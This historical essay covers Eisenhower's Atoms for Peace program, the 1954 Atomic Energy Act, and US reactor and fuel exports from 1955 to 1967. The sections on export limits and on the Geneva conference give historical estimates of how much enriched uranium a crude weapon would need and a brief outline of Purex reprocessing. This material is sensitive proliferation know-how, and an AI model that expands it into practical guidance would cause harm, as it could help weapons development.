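On October 30, five weeks before the speech, Eisenhower had approved a new defense strategy, NSC 162/2, usually called the New Look. The Korean War had driven up military spending. According to a memorandum from the State Department's Office of the Historian, some of his advisers wanted to meet the cost of security first, while others thought that a weakened economy was itself a threat to the country. The New Look was cheaper because it relied less on soldiers and more on nuclear weapons. In a war, the United States would consider these weapons "as available for use as other munitions."

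The Arms Control Association puts the American stockpile at 1,005 weapons when Eisenhower took office and more than 20,000 when he left, an average increase of more than six a day for eight years. Krige gives slightly lower figures, 841 in 1952 and 18,638 in 1960. On either count, the United States built up its arsenal faster than ever before while offering to contribute some of its bomb material to a bank.

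American officials disagreed about whether the speech had put the buildup in question. *The Special Assistant to the President (Jackson) to the President*, a letter from late December, describes an angry argument between Robert Bowie, the State Department's planning chief, and Frank Nash of the Defense Department. Bowie thought Eisenhower's words committed the United States to discuss atomic disarmament even if armies stayed as they were. Nash called that suicidal, since it would leave the United States outnumbered in troops and conventional weapons just as the military was reorganizing around nuclear ones.

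Jackson sided with Nash and told the meeting that Eisenhower had never meant "to interfere with the planned build-up." In *Eisenhower Questions Nuclear Disarmament and Orders Further Study of America's Atomic Strategy*, Eisenhower (1953) replied on December 31 with reservations about Jackson's argument. He thought total disarmament unrealistic because the Soviet Union would never accept the strict inspections it required. But he also worried that atomic weapons favored whichever country was willing to attack by surprise, and he did not think the American lead should settle the matter. He asked to meet with Jackson, Strauss and the secretaries of state and defense to examine it further.

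### The Soviet reply and the failure of the bank

The first Soviet reaction came from propagandists. The commentator Boris Leontyev accused Eisenhower of threatening atomic war, the Federation of American Scientists reported in its January 1954 newsletter. The Soviet government's official reply in December 1953 was more careful. It agreed to talk but also wanted to discuss an unconditional promise by all sides never to use atomic or hydrogen weapons. Early in 1954, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, gave American diplomats a draft of such a declaration, which the Office of the Historian has published.

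The United States was unlikely to promise not to use nuclear weapons. The promise would have ruled out using the weapons on which the New Look depended, while leaving the Soviet army the same size, and no one could have verified it before a war began. The Soviet government had reason to be wary of the bank, because Eisenhower's aides had designed it to burden the Soviet Union more than the United States.

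Soviet officials also found a flaw in the plan for sharing reactors. They asked how the United States could hope to limit the spread of nuclear weapons by helping other countries build power reactors, when those reactors would make plutonium. Historians usually attribute this objection to Molotov, and *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* places it in private talks in March 1954. Strauss's liquid solution protected only the material inside the bank, not the plutonium that would form in the fuel once a country had put it in a reactor.

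Bowie's staff eventually recommended that the new agency run multinational fuel centers, so that developing countries would not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel themselves. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report had recommended something similar in 1946. But the agency did not exist yet, and only four countries knew how to do the work. The AEC also set up a group to study controls on fissile material sent abroad for power reactors, according to a State Department memorandum in the National Security Archive.

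The answer was weak partly because the administration was more worried about the Soviet Union's supply of bomb material. In 1956 Dulles told Congress that the main attraction of Atoms for Peace, together with a proposed halt to making such material, was keeping the Soviet Union from acquiring enough for "a completely devastating attack" on the United States. A few kilograms of plutonium in India or Brazil hardly mattered by comparison. Economical power reactors also seemed at least ten years away, so the administration appeared to have plenty of time to deal with their plutonium.

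The bank never took enough material out of Soviet or American stockpiles to slow the arms race. When the talks with Moscow stalled, the United States drafted a charter for the agency with seven friendly governments, according to a document in the National Security Archive. They included Belgium, Australia, Portugal and South Africa, which had uranium at home or in their colonies. In the summer of 1955 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, offered to contribute fissile material once governments had agreed on the agency. But by then the United States was making its own agreements with individual countries, which gave it more control and more of the credit.

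Even a working bank might not have slowed the arms race. Three weeks after the speech, Bowie (1953) pointed out in *Memorandum by the Director of the Policy Planning Staff (Bowie)* that full control of atomic energy would have to cover production, storage and use, including production in secret plants. A bank could remove only a small part of existing stocks and put no limit on weapons production. The first American contribution, according to Krige, was 100 kilograms. If all of it was uranium-235, that was four times what the IAEA now counts as a significant quantity. The figure later rose to 40,000 kilograms, but the United States could still build all the weapons it wanted.

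### Exhibitions, films and the New Delhi fair

Jackson wanted quick results that people could see. His December letter suggested a half-hour television talk, a sympathetic speech by a diplomat who was neither American nor British, and a leak to the press that officials were already working on the details. He wanted the missions of the US Information Agency, which ran American publicity abroad, to get articles written by "the best available intellectual in the best available intellectual publication." He also proposed building a power reactor in Berlin, where the Soviet Union had cut off supplies by land in 1948, and thought the effect would be "absolutely electrifying."

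By February 1954 the Operations Coordinating Board, the White House committee that carried out national security policy, had a broader plan. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Operations Coordinating Board Develops a Strategy to Promote Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace* (1954) describes its two parts. The practical part included an international school for scientists in the United States and larger supplies of radioisotopes, the radioactive materials used in medicine and research. The other part was publicity through radio, television, films, schools, unions, churches and farm leaders. The planners stressed that the program needed tangible results to convince people abroad, so the publicity created a demand for reactors and training.

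The need for good publicity soon grew. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. It was more than twice as powerful as its designers expected. Radioactive ash fell on islanders and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, about 80 nautical miles away. Most of its 23 crew members became ill, and one died that September. Eisenhower worried that the world would think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." Krige dates the test to 1953 and treats the outcry as a reason for the speech, but the test took place three months after the speech, so the outcry can explain only the campaign's later expansion.

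Japan was an important target. *'Atoms for Peace' Was Never All That Peaceful* (Song, 2023) quotes a Pentagon official who argued in 1953 that people would accept the atomic bomb "far more readily" if atomic energy also had constructive uses. In 1955 the newspaper owner Matsutaro Shoriki, who was working with the CIA, sponsored an Atoms for Peace exhibition in Japan. American officials soon credited themselves with persuading the Japanese public to accept atomic energy by the beginning of 1956. But they were judging their own work, and Japanese politicians and companies had their own reasons to want nuclear power.

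Businesses also took part in the campaign. John Jay Hopkins, whose company built submarines, visited Japan in 1955 as an informal emissary for the program, according to the historian Jacob Hamblin's *The Disneyfication of Atomic Power* (2021). Walt Disney's 1957 television film *Our Friend the Atom* compared atomic energy to a powerful genie that people could put to work.

The largest audience was in India. In late 1955 the United States mounted an exhibit at a trade fair in New Delhi, with a 30-foot-high diagram of a reactor, working models and "hot" laboratories of the kind scientists use to handle radioactive material. Nearly two million people came, according to the Arms Control Association. India's nuclear chief, Homi Bhabha, did not need persuading, but the turnout may have made it easier for him to ask for money. The association credits the wider campaign with creating interest in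 nuclear research in countries that had no program before, including Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan.

### What Eisenhower wanted

Historians disagree about whether Eisenhower meant the speech as arms control or as propaganda. The Eisenhower Library takes the most favorable view, that he felt a moral duty to warn the world and to find a better use for the atom. Hewlett and Holl, the AEC's official historians, worked from the agency's records for *Atoms for Peace and War* (1989), which treats the speech alongside Eisenhower's other disarmament efforts. The strongest documentary evidence for the arms control interpretation comes from Eisenhower's own writings. He thought of the pool, continued with it after Strauss called it impractical, and questioned Jackson's account of his intentions.

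The journalist Peter Lyon, quoted in Glick-Unterman's *Atomizing Iran*, judged the speech "an unmixed triumph" as psychological warfare. Kenneth Osgood reached a similar view in *Total Cold War* (2006), using the plans of the officials who ran the campaign. He sees it as an effort to make the public less afraid of nuclear weapons while the government built more of them. Krige, relying on the New Look papers and the memo about "X," calls Atoms for Peace a "polyvalent propaganda exercise," meaning that it served several purposes at once. Hamblin also calls the campaign propaganda. Jackson's letters strongly support these views. He boasted that the Soviet government could hardly have replied differently "short of admitting that they had been hopelessly trapped."

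Some of the evidence for a cover-up is weaker than it looks. Glick-Unterman finds it revealing that Eisenhower told Churchill, days before the speech, that atomic weapons were becoming a normal part of a country's armament. But Eisenhower said almost the same thing publicly at the United Nations and added that the American stockpile was growing daily. He would probably have left that out if he had been trying to hide the buildup.

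Chernus, in *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace*, offers an alternative to reading the speech as either sincere or a cover. He reads it closely with the speeches that led up to it and argues that giving it was itself an act of policy as well as a justification of policy. In his account, Eisenhower believed both that only nuclear preparedness could protect the country and that nuclear power offered hope, so he did not have to choose between the two.

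Eisenhower's diary supports the view that his motives were mixed. In an entry dated December 10, 1953, two days after the speech, he listed first the hope of getting the Soviet Union to work with the United States on something uncontroversial. He also noted that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. He seems to have wanted the Soviet government to accept his proposal, on terms that would leave the United States ahead.

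Eisenhower took the same approach later, when he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop making fissile material for weapons. According to the National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are*, he was worried about the spread of nuclear weapons and observed that a halt would leave the United States with a "very substantial nuclear capability." The Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin asked why his government should agree when the Americans had been producing the material for five years longer.

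## Business pressure and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954

American companies had been pressing for changes to the 1946 law since well before Eisenhower's speech.

### Companies and secret reactor data

Private companies took part in nuclear work even under the government monopoly. The AEC owned the plants, but contractors ran them. Time magazine reported that two companies, General Electric and Carbide & Carbon, held almost half, by value, of the AEC's contracts with major firms. Electric utilities, the most likely buyers of reactors, had no such role. They could not own a reactor, and most of the data they needed to judge whether one would be profitable was secret.

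Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, let a few executives examine the agency's work. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes an advisory group he set up in 1947 under the president of the Detroit Edison Company. After a year, the group asked the AEC to declassify more information and talk more with industry. A second committee began examining secret reactor data in August 1949, but the AEC turned its attention back to weapons after the Soviet atomic test that month. After resigning, Lilienthal complained in *Collier's* in June 1950 that "no Soviet industrial monopoly is more completely owned by the state" than the American atom.

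At about the same time, Charles Thomas of the Monsanto Chemical Company offered to build and run reactors at his company's expense. The reactors would make both electricity and plutonium. Thomas did not expect the electricity to compete with power from coal, but the government needed plutonium for bombs, and selling it would cover the difference. Dow Chemical and Detroit Edison made a similar offer that autumn.

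The AEC responded in January 1951 with the Industrial Participation Program, which gave engineers from selected companies security clearances to study secret reactor data and report on whether a plant was feasible. Two more teams joined, one led by Commonwealth Edison of Chicago and the other by the engineering firm Bechtel and the utility Pacific Gas and Electric. The AEC then temporarily stopped negotiating with newcomers because its technical staff was too busy, according to Physics Today's *AEC News* (1951). In 1952 it held a second round and accepted Dow and Detroit Edison's offer of a $250,000 program of further study and development, according to Physics Today's *Industrial Atomic Power* (1952).

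Most of the teams planned to sell plutonium. Bechtel and Pacific Gas and Electric studied a reactor that would use natural uranium and heavy water and produce 500 megawatts of heat. At one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, it could have made about 180 kilograms in a year of continuous operation, or almost 23 significant quantities. The first business case for civilian nuclear power in the United States therefore depended on the demand for bombs. Davis (2013), in *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace*, notes that only one such dual-purpose reactor ever ran in the country, at Hanford.

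Some evidence suggested that secrecy was harming industry less than industry spokesmen implied. A committee from engineering societies and the business press told the AEC in 1951 that it had found no "huge amount" of valuable secret information, according to Physics Today's *AEC Group Reports* (1951). But the committee had searched patent files and material on one method of enrichment, while the utilities wanted reactor data.

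### The case for private reactors

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a panel of nine senators and nine representatives that oversaw the AEC, took up the subject in 1952. In June 1953 it opened a month of public hearings, at which more than 50 people spoke for 46 companies, agencies and other organizations. They generally agreed that atomic power mattered to the future economy, and most said it would need government help.

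Supporters of private ownership argued that companies would find the cheapest designs if they could invest and compete. Walker Cisler, by then president of Detroit Edison, told Congress in 1954 that industry wanted to look for economical methods "using its own funds." Alfred Iddles of Babcock and Wilcox, which made industrial equipment, warned that companies would invest only if the terms were attractive.

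Foreign competition made nuclear power urgent for the United States, even though the country did not need the electricity soon. A presidential commission had suggested in 1952 that world shortages of fossil fuel might become serious as early as 1975, still more than 20 years away. Gordon Dean, the departing AEC chairman, told the 1953 hearings that losing the lead in nuclear power would be a major setback to the country's position in the world. Britain was making rapid progress, and the Soviet Union worried American officials even more. AEC commissioner Thomas Murray warned that October that countries in need of energy would move closer to the Soviet Union if it won the "nuclear power race."

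These warnings were more about prestige and alliances than sales, but the administration was also thinking about markets. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) reports that the administration expected the growth of an American nuclear industry to depend at first on nuclear power expanding in Europe and elsewhere, where the need for new energy was more pressing. By 1955 the National Security Council wanted the AEC to develop small reactors that might compete abroad. The next year, Democrats accused the administration of falling behind in the race for "world markets."

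The AEC's staff had envisioned a government program with private assistance, while Eisenhower's National Security Council wanted private development with government assistance. Dean proposed a partnership but left open how much each side would pay. In a message to Congress on February 17, 1954, Eisenhower favored private enterprise, which he said would bring the most progress "at the least cost to the public."

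### Public power and the "give away"

Many Democrats thought the public had already paid for the technology by financing the research, the laboratories and the enrichment plants. Supporters of public power objected that the bill would "give away" the results to private interests. They wanted the government to lead reactor development and feared that a few companies would control atomic electricity.

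The administration shared part of this concern. Companies with AEC contracts had a head start of several years, and Eisenhower warned that they could use patents to shut out competitors. He asked Congress to make patent owners license essential inventions to others for a limited period.

An unrelated contract made the dispute much more bitter. Under the proposed Dixon-Yates deal, the AEC would buy electricity from a coal-fired plant that private utilities planned to build on the Mississippi River, instead of buying it from the government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority. Democrats suspected the administration of using the AEC to weaken the authority. When the atomic energy bill reached the Senate, opponents held one of the longest filibusters in its history.

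The Joint Committee wrote its own bill. Its chairman, Sterling Cole, had refused to introduce the AEC's drafts because they gave the president almost unlimited authority at home and abroad. The committee took the licensing rules almost word for word from the 1934 law on broadcasting. The House passed the bill by 231 votes to 154 on July 26, and the Senate by 57 to 28 the next day. After the two chambers settled their differences, Eisenhower signed it on August 30.

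Private companies won the right to own reactors, and advocates of public power won safeguards against monopoly and some preferences. When the AEC sold electricity from its own plants, it had to favor public bodies, cooperatives and private utilities serving neglected high-cost areas. It also had to favor public and cooperative applicants if they competed with private ones for a limited number of commercial licenses. Before issuing any commercial license, it had to ask the attorney general whether the license would harm competition. The AEC could not go into the power business itself and could sell only the electricity that its research and production plants generated as a byproduct.

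The rules on commercial licenses had little effect at first because they applied only after the AEC had formally found that a type of reactor was of "practical value." Until Congress dropped that requirement in 1970, the AEC licensed power plants as research and development, so the preference for public applicants and the attorney general's review did not apply to them.

### What the new law allowed

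Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company could own and operate a reactor with an AEC license, but the government still owned the plutonium and enriched uranium inside it. The AEC had argued that government ownership was impractical, and most companies agreed. The Joint Committee insisted on it because it thought Congress would never let private owners hold enough material for a bomb. A company therefore borrowed its fuel, usually for a fee, and received a "fair price" for any plutonium it made. The AEC could guarantee that price for up to seven years. Congress allowed private ownership of these materials in August 1964.

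The 1954 act let inventors patent methods of producing fissile material, though not inventions useful only in weapons. Inventions made under AEC contracts normally belonged to the government. The AEC could require owners of other important patents to license them to competitors for a reasonable royalty if the owners had applied before September 1, 1959. The Joint Committee's first draft had no transition period of compulsory licensing, and Congress added one after the AEC and Eisenhower objected.

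The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued access permits to companies that wanted Restricted Data for civilian work, but their employees first had to pass a background investigation. The AEC reported growing demand for secret information useful to industry around the time it issued its first three construction permits for power reactors.

Restricted Data was still secret from its creation, but the AEC now had to review it continuously and release whatever it could without "undue risk" to defense and security. That wording let officials weigh the benefits of publication against the danger. If the data mainly concerned the military use of atomic weapons, the Defense Department had to agree to its release, and the president settled any dispute.

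*Other countries.* The United States could now share fissile material, reactors and Restricted Data with another country under an agreement for cooperation. Section 123 of the Act required the other government to guarantee that it would:

- maintain the security standards set out in the agreement;
- not use any transferred material for atomic weapons, for research on them or for "any other military purpose";
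- not pass material or Restricted Data to unauthorized people or, unless the agreement allowed it, to another country.

The president had to find in writing that the agreement would promote American defense and security without creating an unreasonable risk to them. The agreement then went to the Joint Committee for 30 days while Congress was in session. Neither chamber had to vote on the agreement before a country could receive a reactor.

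The peaceful-use guarantee was narrow. It covered "any material to be transferred," but did not mention the plutonium a reactor would make from that material or the knowledge its operators would gain. Section 123 also did not require inspections. Negotiators could add stricter terms, and the AEC included safeguards in its agreements, but their strength depended on what the AEC considered satisfactory. The Act also let the AEC authorize Americans to help produce fissile material abroad without an agreement for cooperation, if it found the work would not harm American interests.

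### What stayed secret

Congress kept the three fields of Restricted Data it had defined in 1946. Anything in them that the AEC had not released remained secret, but the rules on telling other governments now varied:

- **Weapon design and manufacture.** Civilian agreements could not cover this. The Defense Department could give military allies some information for planning and training, including a weapon's size, weight, shape and explosive power, but not important details of its nuclear components.
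- **Production of fissile material.** Unreleased details of enrichment and plutonium production stayed secret from the public. However, the president could authorize the AEC to share them with another government for peaceful purposes.
- **Reactors.** Unreleased data on using fissile material to produce energy also stayed secret, but the AEC could share information on reactor development under an agreement.

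The law therefore protected bomb design much more firmly than it protected the means of making bomb material, although the material was harder to obtain than the design. Much depended on how the AEC and the president used their discretion.

### Who paid for the first power plants

Cisler had told Congress that industry would spend its own money, but few companies were willing to pay the full cost of a reactor. In early 1954 the AEC began a five-year program of experimental reactors because the country had no viable civilian power projects. The largest was a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, with an electrical capacity of 60 megawatts.

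Shippingport grew out of a reactor that the navy had wanted for an aircraft carrier and that the administration had canceled as too expensive. The AEC put the new project under Hyman Rickover, the naval officer in charge of submarine reactors, and hired Westinghouse to design it. The AEC owned the reactor and paid most of its cost. The Duquesne Light Company contributed to that cost, provided the site and the turbines, and agreed to run the plant and buy its steam.

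Eisenhower began construction of the plant on September 6, 1954, a week after signing the Act. He waved a neutron source over a detector, which sent a signal to start a bulldozer 1,200 miles away. Officials already knew that the plant could not produce electricity at a competitive cost. It was completed on schedule in 1957 and helped make ordinary water the favored coolant and moderator for American power reactors.

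The AEC wanted private companies to own the next plants. Under its Power Demonstration Reactor Program, announced in January 1955, it would lend them the fuel, charge only for what they burned, provide laboratory work and help pay for development. Four groups applied, but two proposed government projects in which industry would only take part. The AEC faced what Holl and colleagues call the "Shippingport dilemma." The more it paid, the less private the industry became, but without its help companies might build very little.

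A section of the Act headed "No Subsidy" barred the AEC from spending money to build or operate licensed reactors. But it exempted research contracts, and the Act defined research to include demonstrating that a reactor was commercially useful. Some companies took larger risks. The group led by Commonwealth Edison, for example, withdrew from the demonstration program and built its Dresden plant near Chicago without federal construction money.

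Supporters of public power thought private industry was moving too slowly. In 1956 Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee and Representative Chet Holifield of California proposed that the AEC build six large nuclear plants in different parts of the country. Strauss suspected them of wanting an atomic version of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The Senate passed their bill easily, but the House defeated it by twelve votes.

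Reactor manufacturers also demanded government cover for serious accidents beyond what private insurers would sell, and Congress provided it in the Price-Anderson Act of September 1957. Plant operators had to buy as much private insurance as they could get, and the government would then cover up to another $500 million in claims for each accident. The law capped total liability at the two amounts combined, so victims had no claim against the operator or its suppliers for damage above that limit.

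Even with this help, competitive nuclear power was still years away. In 1960 the AEC hoped to reach it by 1968, but only in parts of the country where other fuels were expensive. Two years later it told President John F. Kennedy that the programs of the 1950s had left the industry with too much capital and too little work.

### Promoting and regulating at the same time

The AEC had to promote nuclear power and keep it safe while continuing to make bombs. Members of the Joint Committee had considered splitting the civilian work between two agencies, but qualified engineers were scarce, and they feared that separate agencies would compete for staff and work at cross-purposes. They said little about safety in the 1954 debate and left the standards to the AEC. For research reactors and experimental power plants, the law required the AEC to impose only the "minimum amount" of regulation it needed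 to meet its obligations.

Many AEC officials worried more about stifling the industry than about regulating it too lightly. Commissioner Willard Libby said in early 1955 that the great danger was that atomic power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation." The physicist Edward Teller, who had chaired the AEC's first reactor safety committee, recalled that friends had called it the "Committee for Reactor Prevention." The committee asked designers to imagine the worst possible accident and show that it could not happen, then tried to think of a worse one.

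The conflict became public over a reactor that a group led by Detroit Edison wanted to build near Detroit. It was a breeder, designed to make more fissile material than it burned. In June 1956 the AEC's safety advisers reported that they lacked enough information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. The commissioners issued a construction permit two months later, deferring the unresolved safety questions until the company applied to operate the plant. Labor unions sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961.

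The AEC sometimes put safety ahead of promoting the industry. In 1960 it tightened its limits on workers' exposure to radiation on the advice of an independent expert committee, although many people who commented on the draft considered the lower limits unnecessary. But the commissioners who made such choices were also responsible for the industry's growth. Congress kept this arrangement until it abolished the AEC in the mid-1970s.

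The AEC had a similar conflict abroad. It wanted foreign countries to adopt American reactors, but the 1954 Act also required it to submit civilian agreements for cooperation to the president and recommend whether to approve them.

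## Exporting reactors, fuel and training, 1955–1967

### The 1955 directive

In March 1955 Eisenhower approved NSC 5507/2, a National Security Council directive on sharing civilian nuclear technology abroad. The State Department and Atomic Energy Commission's *Joint Progress Report (State Department and AEC) on Implementation of NSC 5507/2* (1957) quotes its six aims. The United States aimed to keep its lead in civilian nuclear technology, especially power reactors, and to help friendly countries develop the technology as quickly as possible. This help was meant to draw those countries closer together and keep the Soviet Union from winning them over with its own nuclear aid. The United States also wanted to protect its access to foreign uranium and prevent the diversion of fissile material to weapons.

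Five of the six aims gave officials a reason to export. The sixth, like the 1954 Act, covered only the material that the United States supplied. By 1957 the State Department and Atomic Energy Commission thought it at least as important to control the plutonium that foreign reactors would make with American help.

The directive predicted that other countries would finish only a few large reactors before 1960, so the program began with research reactors. Exported uranium could not be of "weapons quality," and countries would ordinarily have to send used fuel to American plants for reprocessing. The directive also called for a study of a nuclear-powered merchant ship to advertise the program in foreign ports. By 1960 American shipbuilders had nearly finished one, the *Savannah*.

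### The research-reactor package

Most countries started with an agreement for a research reactor, on nearly identical terms. Turkey's was the first to take effect, in June 1955. According to a press release accompanying Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on Approving a Proposed Agreement With Turkey*, the AEC would lease Turkey up to 6 kilograms of uranium-235, out of 100 kilograms that Eisenhower had set aside for research abroad.

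The agreement with Israel, signed that July, is typical. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement for co-operation concerning civil uses of atomic energy* (1955) gives its terms:

- **Fuel.** The AEC would lease uranium enriched to no more than 20%. Israel could hold 6 kilograms of uranium-235 at a time, plus whatever the AEC thought necessary to keep the reactor running while used fuel cooled or was in transit.
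- **Return.** Israel would send used fuel back to the AEC without altering it, which ruled out reprocessing. When the agreement expired in 1960, it would return all leased fuel at its own expense.
- **Use.** Israel gave the peaceful-use guarantee that the 1954 Act required.
- **Inspection.** Israel would maintain its own safeguards, keep records of the reactor's power and fuel use, and report once a year. AEC representatives could "observe from time to time" the leased fuel and the reactor.
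- **Secrecy.** The AEC would not share any Restricted Data.

Private companies in the two countries could deal directly with each other, so the reactor itself usually came from an American manufacturer.

The original 1954 plan ruled out American funds for construction, but the AEC later gave grants of $350,000 toward a reactor. That was a large share of the cost of a simple one, as AEC staff had estimated in 1954 that a 1-megawatt pool reactor would cost $500,000, not counting the building, site or fuel. James Lay, the National Security Council's executive secretary, counted 22 grants in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, a progress report to October 1960 and one of several he circulated under that title. The AEC had paid only six of them, because it paid after a country finished its reactor.

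The grants led governments to spend their own money, and most recipients put many times $350,000 into their facilities. But some had no organization that could manage construction, and others would struggle to find enough work for their reactors. The AEC closed the grant program in June 1960, and later requests had to compete with each country's other requests for American aid.

### How close 6 kilograms was to a bomb

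When the National Security Council first ruled out uranium of "weapons quality," nobody had defined the term. AEC staff proposed a definition in 1954 in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Research Reactors for Foreign Application*. They estimated that uranium enriched to less than about 5% could not explode in any quantity. Scientists at Los Alamos thought that 10% was too low for any practical weapon. Above that level, the staff proposed limiting how much one country could hold, using a rough formula for the smallest amount that could produce a 1-kiloton explosion:

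total uranium in kilograms = 2 ÷ C^1.7

Here C is the fraction of uranium-235. At 20% enrichment (C = 0.2), the formula gives about 31 kilograms of uranium, containing 6.2 kilograms of uranium-235. The standard package allowed 6 kilograms of uranium-235, so the limit probably came from this formula. The staff added that making a weapon from so little uranium at 20% enrichment would take "the utmost ingenuity" and that the formula was of limited use at low enrichments.

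The margin is wider under the IAEA's present figures. A significant quantity of uranium enriched to less than 20% contains 75 kilograms of uranium-235, and one package held about 6 kilograms, or 8% of that. A country would have needed more than twelve packages and an enrichment plant. Enriching all 30 kilograms in a package to 90% without losses would have produced 6.7 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, containing about a quarter of the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that the IAEA counts as significant in that form.

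The AEC estimated in 1957 that its agreements committed about three times the amounts they stated, because of the extra allowance for fuel that was cooling or in transit. For a standard package, that would be 18 kilograms of uranium-235, or 24% of a significant quantity, though part of it would be in highly radioactive used fuel.

The 20% enrichment limit did little to hinder reactor users. The Atomic Energy Commission staff calculated that a typical research reactor would need only 20% to 25% more uranium-235 with 20% enriched fuel than with the 93% enriched fuel common in the United States. With 10% enriched fuel, it might need two or three times as much. The staff also calculated that a 30-megawatt reactor using 20% enriched fuel would make about 0.6 grams of plutonium a day. At that rate, it would take more than 36 years to make 8 kilograms.

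### The change to 90% fuel

The first exceptions were for materials testing reactors, which need intense radiation to test metals and fuels. In March 1958, the AEC allowed 90% enriched fuel for research reactors in general, according to an earlier *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* covering the first half of that year. No single core could contain more than 8 kilograms of uranium-235, and the receiving country had to accept the stricter safeguards that the United States required in power reactor agreements.

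The AEC favored 90% enriched fuel because reactors using it would be cheaper to run and more efficient, and because American manufacturers had found it hard to make sound fuel elements at 20%. Neither reason concerned the risk of weapons, which had grown considerably. An 8-kilogram core held about a third of a significant quantity, so three unused cores held nearly a full one. The uranium needed no further enrichment, only chemical processing to recover it from the fuel.

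The change looks even bigger under the AEC's 1954 formula, which gives 2.4 kilograms of uranium at 90% enrichment as the minimum for a 1-kiloton explosion. A full core contained 8.9 kilograms, nearly four times as much.

### Training and the Geneva conference

A country with a reactor also needed people who could run it. In December 1954 American officials planned to open a reactor school at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, the following March, according to a *Special Report* (1954) on the program. The school, which became the International School of Nuclear Science and Engineering, worked with North Carolina State College and Pennsylvania State University. Its first seven courses enrolled 328 foreign students. By 1960 students could learn the basics elsewhere, so Argonne taught only more advanced material.

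Others learned to use radioisotopes at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the AEC had admitted foreign students since February 1949, before Atoms for Peace. In the year to June 1960, more than 1,100 people from 52 countries took formal courses or trained on the job at AEC sites. The United States also opened a center in Puerto Rico for Latin American students, but only about 20 came in 1959. A similar center for Asia, planned for the Philippines, never attracted enough interest from other governments.

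The United Nations held its first conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy in Geneva in August 1955. The United States had proposed the meeting, and it declassified hundreds of studies and flew in a working pool reactor for it. A photograph published by the Idaho National Laboratory shows delegates admiring the glow that radiation produced in the reactor's water. The State Department and Atomic Energy Commission called the conference the greatest concrete achievement of Atoms for Peace up to 1957.

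Scientists at Geneva also described the chemistry of reprocessing, much of which Smyth had left out of his report ten years earlier. In Purex, the main American process, operators dissolve used fuel in nitric acid and mix the solution with an organic solvent. Uranium and plutonium pass into the solvent, while most of the radioactive waste stays in the acid. Operators then change the plutonium chemically so that it leaves the solvent without the uranium. A country could now start from a process known to work, though it still had to design and build a heavily shielded plant.

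The release of information continued after Geneva. In December 1956 the United States, Britain and Canada agreed to declassify everything essential to designing, building and running civilian power reactors. Unlike leased fuel, this information could not be recalled. Declassification allowed the AEC to cooperate with foreign governments on power reactors without first negotiating arrangements to protect secrets.

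### How much the United States exported

The program grew fastest in its first three years. By February 1957 American officials had negotiated 43 agreements for cooperation, and American companies had sold 16 research reactors in 12 countries. By June 1958, 41 agreements were in force with 39 countries and the city of West Berlin; 29 covered only research and 12 also covered power. A year later, 17 American research reactors were running abroad and 16 more were under construction, according to the *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* for the year to June 1959. By October 1960 about 2,500 foreigners had trained in the United States, and more than 4,700 had visited its nuclear laboratories and plants.

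The AEC published inconsistent figures for its fuel exports. In 1959 it put total exports of uranium-235 at 286 kilograms, but a year later it gave 486 kilograms for roughly the same period. It shipped another 339 kilograms between July 1959 and October 1960, bringing the total to either 625 or 825 kilograms. Using the higher total, uranium-235 made up about 4% of all the uranium shipped, so most of the uranium was far below weapons grade, though some smaller shipments were highly enriched.

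Soviet aid started later and reached fewer countries outside the communist bloc. By 1960 the Soviet Union had agreed to supply research reactors to Yugoslavia and to the United Arab Republic, the union of Egypt and Syria, and had offered one to Indonesia. Nuclear Engineering International's totals for highly enriched uranium cover the entire American and Soviet export programs, which continued long after 1967.

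| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Research reactors outside the communist bloc | 17 running and 16 under construction, June 1959 | 2 supplied or promised, October 1960 |
| Uranium-235 first offered to the IAEA | 5,000 kg | 50 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium exported, all years | more than 25 tons, to 30 countries | more than 11 tons |

The 6-kilogram packages of 1955 posed little danger on their own, but the fuel that replaced them contained, in total, a large amount of bomb material. If all the highly enriched uranium had been 90% uranium-235, the American exports would have come to about 900 significant quantities and the Soviet exports to about 400. The United States later spent decades trying to recover what it had exported.

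### Competition among suppliers

By 1957 about a dozen American companies were offering research reactors for export. Larger contracts drew bidders from several countries. When an Italian utility wanted a power reactor in 1958, six American and three British firms bid to supply it, along with French and Canadian manufacturers. An American company won the contract, but British firms sold reactors to another Italian customer and to Japan.

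Much of this competition was over price. In November 1956 the United States cut its charge for 20% enriched uranium from $25 a gram to about $16. It promised to pay $12 a gram for plutonium that foreign reactors made from American fuel, and to use that plutonium only for peaceful purposes. In 1959 it let some buyers of power reactors pay for their fuel later. These offers could strengthen American control, since a country that depended on American enriched uranium had more to lose by breaking its promises.

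Several governments wanted to avoid that dependence. In 1957 American officials thought that India and, to a lesser degree, Japan were reluctant to rely on the United States, and that France and West Germany had similar concerns. A country could avoid this reliance by choosing a reactor that used natural uranium. The United States was the only large Western exporter of enriched uranium, but many countries could sell natural uranium. By 1959 there was a worldwide surplus of it, so a seller who insisted on inspections could lose the sale to one who did not.

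Western suppliers tried to agree on common terms. Britain put safeguards similar to the American ones in its draft agreements with West Germany and Japan, and Canada told buyers that it would require safeguards on uranium. By mid-1959 all the major Western producers except France were willing to require safeguards, but only if every other producer did too, so France could block the arrangement. When American diplomats asked the Soviet government whether it would apply similar safeguards, it answered evasively. The Soviet government advertised its aid to other communist countries as having "no strings attached," and in 1960 American officials heard that it might offer India a large power reactor on those terms.

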